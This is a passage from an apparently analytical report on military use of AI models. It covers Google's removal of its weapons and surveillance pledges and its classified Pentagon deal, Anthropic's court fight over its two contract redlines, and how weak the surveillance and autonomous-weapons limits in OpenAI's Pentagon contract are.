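An archived copy shows that the four-entry list was still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed the entire list on 4 February, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

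In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and feedback to keep the technology in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and testing to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes". The wording on international law comes from the old list, where it described products Google would refuse to make, but it now describes a goal for managing the products Google makes.

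James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI* (2025). They argued that AI had moved from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and they pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. In their view, "democracies should lead in AI development", and companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

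A Google spokesperson declined to answer The Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. When AFP asked about the change for *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), the company pointed to its blog post, which did not mention the deleted promises.

Afterwards, Google appears to have judged military work by weighing its benefits against its risks. At a recorded staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice president, said the "north star" was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to a second-hand account in Claw Times. Hassabis reportedly told the same meeting that he was "very comfortable" with the approach.

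According to Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, Hassabis also insisted that the principles had not changed. This claim has some basis, because the 2018 principles already used nearly the same balancing test for AI applications in general. But they also excluded weapons and certain kinds of surveillance regardless of the test's result, and Google dropped those exclusions in February 2025. Turner objects that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot later talk itself out of it.

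Turner writes that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on an explicit promise that its AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. In 2018 DeepMind and its co-founders also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

### The classified Pentagon agreement

Google had returned to Pentagon work well before 2025. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* lists Google's share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in December 2022, the use of Gemini on a Pentagon chatbot platform in December 2025, and Gemini agents for unclassified military work in March 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed contracts worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces.

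In late April 2026, Google amended its existing contract to make Gemini available on classified networks. The Pentagon was by then demanding that AI suppliers accept all lawful uses. The technology publication The Information first reported the terms:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system "should not be used for" two purposes: domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".
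- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", in wording that eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and content filters at the government's request.

The evidence for these terms is second-hand. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the first reports relied on a single anonymous source. A Google representative then confirmed the agreement, and a source confirmed the "all lawful use" terms to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The Intercept, which sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts, had not received the classified agreement with Google by September 2026.

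Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that the limits on surveillance and weapons do not bind the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and the contract does not define "appropriate" oversight. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the clause on filters as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants. Bullock and another expert considered the terms weaker than those OpenAI had disclosed from its own agreement.

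Google would also struggle to detect a breach. Classified networks are not connected to the public internet, and Google cannot see what the military asks or how the military uses the answers.

The table compares Google's public position in each period with the reported contract.

| | List, 2018 to 2025 | Principles since February 2025 | Pentagon agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded if injury is the "principal purpose or implementation" | No specific exclusion | Autonomous weapons "should not" use Gemini without appropriate human oversight |
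| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates "internationally accepted norms" | No specific exclusion | Covers only domestic mass surveillance, in the same "should not" wording |
| Who judges a use | Google's reviewers | Google's reviewers | The government, within the law |

The 2018 entry made no distinction between people in the United States and people elsewhere, whereas the contract refers to "domestic" mass surveillance and does not mention mass surveillance of foreigners.

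### The employee letter and Google's defence

In a letter published on 27 April, about 600 employees urged Pichai to refuse classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and a third of them asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among their concerns, and Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) quotes them as objecting to other harmful uses too. They argued that if Google could not see what happened on a classified network, the only sure way to avoid contributing to such harms was to stay off it.

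News of the deal broke within about a day of the letter. According to Turner, senior managers had spent March assuring staff that Google would not sign, and the company never announced the agreement internally.

Google publicly defended the agreement, telling the Washington Examiner that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). A spokesperson told Axios that Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. That statement describes Google's position accurately but does not address the objection that the contract leaves Google unable to enforce that position.

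The protest was smaller than the one over Maven, when roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened employees' bargaining position.

### The drone contest Google left

On 28 April, as news of the classified agreement spread, Bloomberg reported that Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it would not continue.

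Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson added that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

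If the ethics review was decisive, Google still observed a limit on weapons work a year after deleting the written version. The result fits the old list well. A voice-control system for drone swarms is a custom product, and SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* quotes the Pentagon as expecting the contest's technology to affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of autonomous systems. Gemini on a classified network, by contrast, is a general tool, even if an officer uses it to help select a target.

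Turner accepts that the withdrawal shows the ethics review has real power over some projects. He objects that such a review cannot weigh the benefits and harms of the classified agreement, because Google does not know what the military will do with the model. For the drone project, the reviewers had contest rules that stated its purpose.

Google gave a business reason for leaving, so the decision set no public precedent that future customers could cite or employees could hold the company to. The official reason may have been true, and the review may have been only one consideration.

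### Developments since the agreement

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Within days, DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise over military contracts. A Google director resigned in June, complaining about the company's management, according to Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Jeff Dean, the chief scientist whom Turner had lobbied to oppose the agreement, left by early August, but no public information connects his departure to it.

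In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over its current military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC found other employees who had left or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's summary, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). None of these reports describes a return of the 2018 list or tighter Pentagon terms.

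### Changed circumstances or commercial pressure

Google said it dropped the list because technology and geopolitics had changed. The point about technology has some force. The "principal purpose" test can work for a product designed to do one thing, but a model like Gemini can write emails, summarise intelligence and label vehicles in a video, so it has no single principal purpose. The 2018 rule needed revision for such models.

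That would justify rewriting the list, but Google deleted it. The company could have kept a ban on custom weapons systems, which its own reviewers seem to have applied a year later, and added terms for customers who use general models. AI's use by billions of people doesn't justify permitting weapons either.

The geopolitical argument is more relevant, since it gives a reason to work with armed forces. But the 2018 list already allowed a great deal of military work, and Google won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract while the list was in force. Someone who believes democracies need the best AI for their defence could still reasonably think the list went too far, but the argument does not show that a supplier must give up its say over particular uses. As Turner points out, Google could help democratic governments compete with China and still exclude some applications by contract.

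The commercial explanation is that the list lost Google business, and there is evidence for this. Turner writes that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. Turner also quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had left Maven. Competitors took on this kind of work. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over Maven after Google left, and OpenAI and xAI had both accepted classified agreements by 2026.

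The direct revenue is comparatively small. Google's 2025 prototype contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 0.1 percent of the $240 billion order backlog it reported in 2026. Google also withdrew from competition for a $100 million drone prize, which would be hard to understand if money from individual military contracts were the whole explanation.

A broader commercial explanation fits better. The US government buys many other Google services and can also punish the company. In an internal memo predicting that Google would sign, Turner cited the company's government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. By April 2026 the Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. This pressure helps explain why Google accepted such weak limits in 2026. It cannot explain why Google removed the list in February 2025, a year before the Anthropic dispute,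 although the removal came only weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

The two explanations overlap, because a company that decides it ought to support national security also gains a large customer. Google's stated reasons explain reasonably well why it wanted to do more military work, but not why it stopped naming any military work it would refuse. Access to government business is a more convincing explanation for that decision.

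## Anthropic's two limits on military use and the Pentagon's demand to drop them

Two months before Google signed its classified agreement, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose and insisted on keeping two prohibitions in its contract. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

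### The terms for national security customers

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The fullest public record of the terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

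Anthropic gave these customers a looser usage policy than its commercial one. By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But the policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude or how it uses the answers. Claude Gov contains software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the Pentagon to follow the contract, as Google does on classified networks. But Anthropic's terms were firmer than Google's because they prohibited the two uses outright instead of saying the Pentagon "should not" pursue them.

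The Pentagon worked under these terms without treating them as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Who could permit an exception

The court's order does not identify anyone at Anthropic who could grant a waiver. The only account of how a waiver might have worked comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a redline.

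If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic was offering case-by-case waivers. He does not say who would answer the call, how long a permission would last or whether anyone would record it.

Michael later cited Anthropic's waiver offer as proof that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, the offer suited a military customer poorly because, although a waiver makes a ban more flexible, this one would have required an Anthropic executive to decide about a live operation. The company would have had no say in individual missions under a ban with no exceptions.

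### From negotiation to designation

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

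On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), made the demand general policy by directing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

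The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand on 26 February, in the same week that Anthropic removed its separate promise to pause development. He wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He also accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

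At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

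Michael's four-page justification is dated Monday 2 March, the first working day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His use of two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, later led to two separate court cases. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then sent a memo ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the memo 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March.

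The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote that "we are very close here". No agreement followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. On this view, officials decide how the armed forces operate within the law, and a software supplier has no standing to add further limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, took the same position, writing in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it integrates them into sensitive systems.

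The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government, gives a fuller version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It says that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

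Michael's memo relied partly on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the incident was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

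"Veto" could mean a limit written into the contract, a right to approve individual operations, or the ability to switch the software off. Anthropic clearly wanted the contractual limit. The evidence that it wanted to approve operations is mostly Michael's account of the December meeting. According to Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, it could not switch Claude off, because a deployed model is static, Anthropic cannot access it, and a new version goes into use only after the Pentagon and cloud providers have tested it. The government later told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

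The objection to contractual limits is more serious, because an officer planning a lawful operation would have to work out whether it counted as mass surveillance under a private company's policy, possibly in an emergency. But the Pentagon could avoid that problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In a public statement quoted in *The Situation* (Wittes, 2026), he called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable.

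The ban is therefore closer to a stop-rule than to a permanent principle, since it would lift once the technology and the surrounding safeguards were good enough. Anthropic has not said publicly what failure rate would be acceptable or who would judge it. Without such a test, the Pentagon had no way to satisfy the condition, and Anthropic would have had no fixed standard to cite if a customer later claimed that Claude was ready.

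The company's argument about surveillance relied more on law and democratic values. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an essay that January, he had called for "bright red lines" against using AI for totalitarian control within democracies.

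If the law has not caught up with the technology, a clause limited to lawful uses will allow some of the practices that worry Anthropic. The same problem affects weapons, because the Pentagon itself writes some of the rules that an "all lawful uses" clause would leave in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the department's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023. If the Secretary changes the directive, the defence committees in Congress must receive notice and an explanation within 30 days.

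A defender of the Pentagon could answer that Congress should fix gaps in the law because a company has no democratic mandate to do so. That is a good argument against letting Anthropic make rules for the whole government, but a weaker one against letting it decide what it will sell, since the Pentagon can use other suppliers.

### How clear the two terms are

Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the legal publication Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but criticised how the company had drafted its limits. There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Anthropic's complaint refers only to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". Amodei was more specific, describing systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets.

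On that definition, Wittes suspected that the dispute over weapons was largely hypothetical, because the US military did not use such systems and it was unclear whether they would pass legal review. He also pointed out that Anthropic had not said whether Claude could run an air defence system, which targets drones or missiles but regularly kills people with falling debris. Amodei's wording also does not cover an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day after a glance at each, because a human is still in the loop.

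Wittes considered "mass surveillance" a bigger problem, because the ban presumably affects the Pentagon's current uses. The term has no established meaning in US surveillance law. Some mass surveillance is legal, such as using cameras to match everyone approaching the Pentagon against images of known terrorists, or filming road traffic from aircraft. The Pentagon was already asking only for lawful uses, so Anthropic's ban must prohibit some lawful surveillance, but the company had not said which.

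He considered tying the ban to existing statutes, so that Claude could take part only in communications surveillance that Congress has authorised. He rejected this because it would leave out satellite images, purchase records, medical records and DNA databases. He proposed instead that the ban apply to the covert collection of bulk data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or other legal process, whatever the type of data. It would not apply to openly acknowledged work such as disease monitoring.

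Wittes's rule is clearer, but its weakness is that it would ban only the acquisition of data, not its analysis. Governments can already acquire huge amounts of data without AI. A language model arguably adds most by reading and combining more records than any human staff could get through. Under his rule, an agency that lawfully bought location and purchase records could ask Claude to build a profile of every person in them.

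The criticism also applies only to what Anthropic had said publicly. Amodei sent the Pentagon a detailed explanation of the proposed guardrails on 15 January, and the two sides traded contract drafts for three months, so the private definitions may have been more precise. But few outsiders could have stated the limits of the two phrases the company was defending in public.

### The California ruling

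Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March 2026. At a hearing on 30 July, both sides asked for a final ruling (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). On 27 August Lin decided almost all the claims in Anthropic's favour.

Lin's central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on matters of public concern, and Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin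 rejected this, noting that the Pentagon had operated under the same restrictions for two years and was still negotiating after the designation.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

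The government's explanation had changed during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and later argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied on its loss of trust in the company.

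The government also failed to follow required procedures. The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but the record did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, which Lin held violated due process. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

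The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. It remains free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The second law, § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

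On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution.

The wording of § 4713 is broader. Bot Mutiny says the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. They found that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

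Read literally, this reasoning applies to much more than the two bans. Every developer shapes its model's behaviour in training, and most train their models to refuse some requests. A government could therefore call almost any AI supplier this kind of risk, though it would still have to justify excluding that supplier.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised a similar objection in dissent. She thought "manipulate" should mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, because the statute lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for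 relying on a dictionary when the statute's wording suggests that Congress had different threats in mind.

### Why the results differ

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulation", with no bad motive required |
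| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful because of urgency, and any statutory error was harmless |
| Outcome | Set aside the § 3252 designation and the wider bans | Left the § 4713 designation in force |

The difference comes partly from the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition in § 3252, so a company can be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

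On free speech, however, the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential term. The courts may have disagreed partly because the cases differed in scope. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which contained most of the hostile language and went far beyond what a customer must do to stop using a product. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

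The courts also disagreed about whether the missing notice made a difference. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The D.C. Circuit concluded from this later exchange that earlier notice would not have changed the outcome. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, because the original assessment was based on a misunderstanding of how Claude works.

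### Appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that month.

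The government had appealed the March temporary order in the California case, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the bans on use by other agencies and on unrelated business with military contractors have no legal force.

### What the refusal cost and gained

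The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated it could lose far more because the government's measures affected other customers. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own forecasts, although the government did not rebut them.

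The documented losses are smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts and cited news reports of its growing revenue. Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because they described a period when her order was already protecting the company.

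Anthropic also remained useful to the government. In April it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos. A company whose product the government could replace more easily might have lost that access after a public refusal.

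The refusal also brought Anthropic allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, as did former military leaders, 149 former judges and several civil liberties groups. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government. The briefs for Anthropic did not change the result, but they suggest that the refusal strengthened its standing with people who follow AI policy, including its competitors' employees.

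Anthropic never agreed to the uses its two limits forbid, but the limits had less effect on what the Pentagon can do with AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google followed in April.

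## OpenAI's Pentagon contract: limits defined by existing law

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024, when the company removed the ban without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. Two years later OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks under a contract that permits "all lawful purposes". Most of the limits in the contract's published text repeat what the law and Pentagon policy already require.

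### The 2024 change to the usage policy

The old policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. An army could now use ChatGPT for paperwork or logistics without breaching an explicit term.

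OpenAI first said the change was part of a rewrite to make the policy "clearer" and "more readable". Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later added that the company wanted to do national security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason is more convincing because the old wording was already clear. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, and pointed out that weapons development and warfare are often lawful.

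### The three redlines and the contract text

On 28 February 2026, a day after reaching the classified agreement, OpenAI published three redlines and part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The redlines rule out mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores.

Unlike OpenAI's redlines, the contract clauses have conditions. The opening clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Each use must comply with applicable law, meet operational requirements and follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not identify the protocols.

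Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore applies only where such a rule exists. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest essay whose anonymous authors consulted an expert in national security law, finds that only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". When the Pentagon updated the directive in 2023, the official responsible for it told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

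The contract also cites the directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment. This requirement could keep an unreliable weapon out of use, but it does not ban autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

The contract bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that existing rules require a human to approve. It does not add a human check where those rules lack one.

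The contract requires intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several named laws and orders. It bars the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also bars use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it.

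Defining a redline by reference to law means that military lawyers already know the rules and a private supplier does not have to invent its own. An illegal use would also breach the contract, which gives OpenAI new grounds to object. But such a redline adds no protection against harmful uses that are legal, and the Pentagon writes some of the rules and is the first to interpret them.

### What the additions of 2 March changed

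The agreement drew immediate criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One problem was that the original text covered only "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers.

On 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. The first bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

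These clauses are much stronger than the original. They cover domestic surveillance of any scale and appear to prohibit something the Pentagon considers legal. A government lawyer could argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to illegal surveillance, but then the reference to purchased data would have little purpose.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are the main weakness in the contract's limits. When US agencies collect data in bulk for a foreign intelligence purpose, they treat any Americans' data they sweep up as "incidental". *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, Tech Policy Press, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the purchase would have covered 980,000 Americans, and the military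 could still say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two published clauses contains this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the promise was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

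Laperruque calls the exclusion meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could get another Pentagon office to run its requests. The boundaries between agencies can also be unclear. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command when it made the announcement. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once led that command and the NSA at the same time.

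### Bought location data under both versions

Suppose an Army command suspects a foreign visitor of spying and buys six months of phone location records for everyone in a US city. The command is not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion does not apply.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US authorities can lawfully buy such data and have AI analyse it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk phone location data and does not think it needs a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but Laperruque notes that no independent court has decided whether buying the data is legal.

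If the purchase is lawful, the two versions of the contract lead to different results for three requests the command might make. The table gives a plausible reading of the published text, which no court has interpreted.

| Request to the model | Text of 28 February | With the additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Find every phone that was near the visitor's phone | Allowed, because the search has a defined foreign intelligence purpose | Probably allowed, because the visitor is the target and Americans' data is incidental |
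| Trace one American contact's movements over six months | Probably allowed, because a search for one person is not "unconstrained" | Prohibited on an ordinary reading, as deliberate tracking with purchased data |
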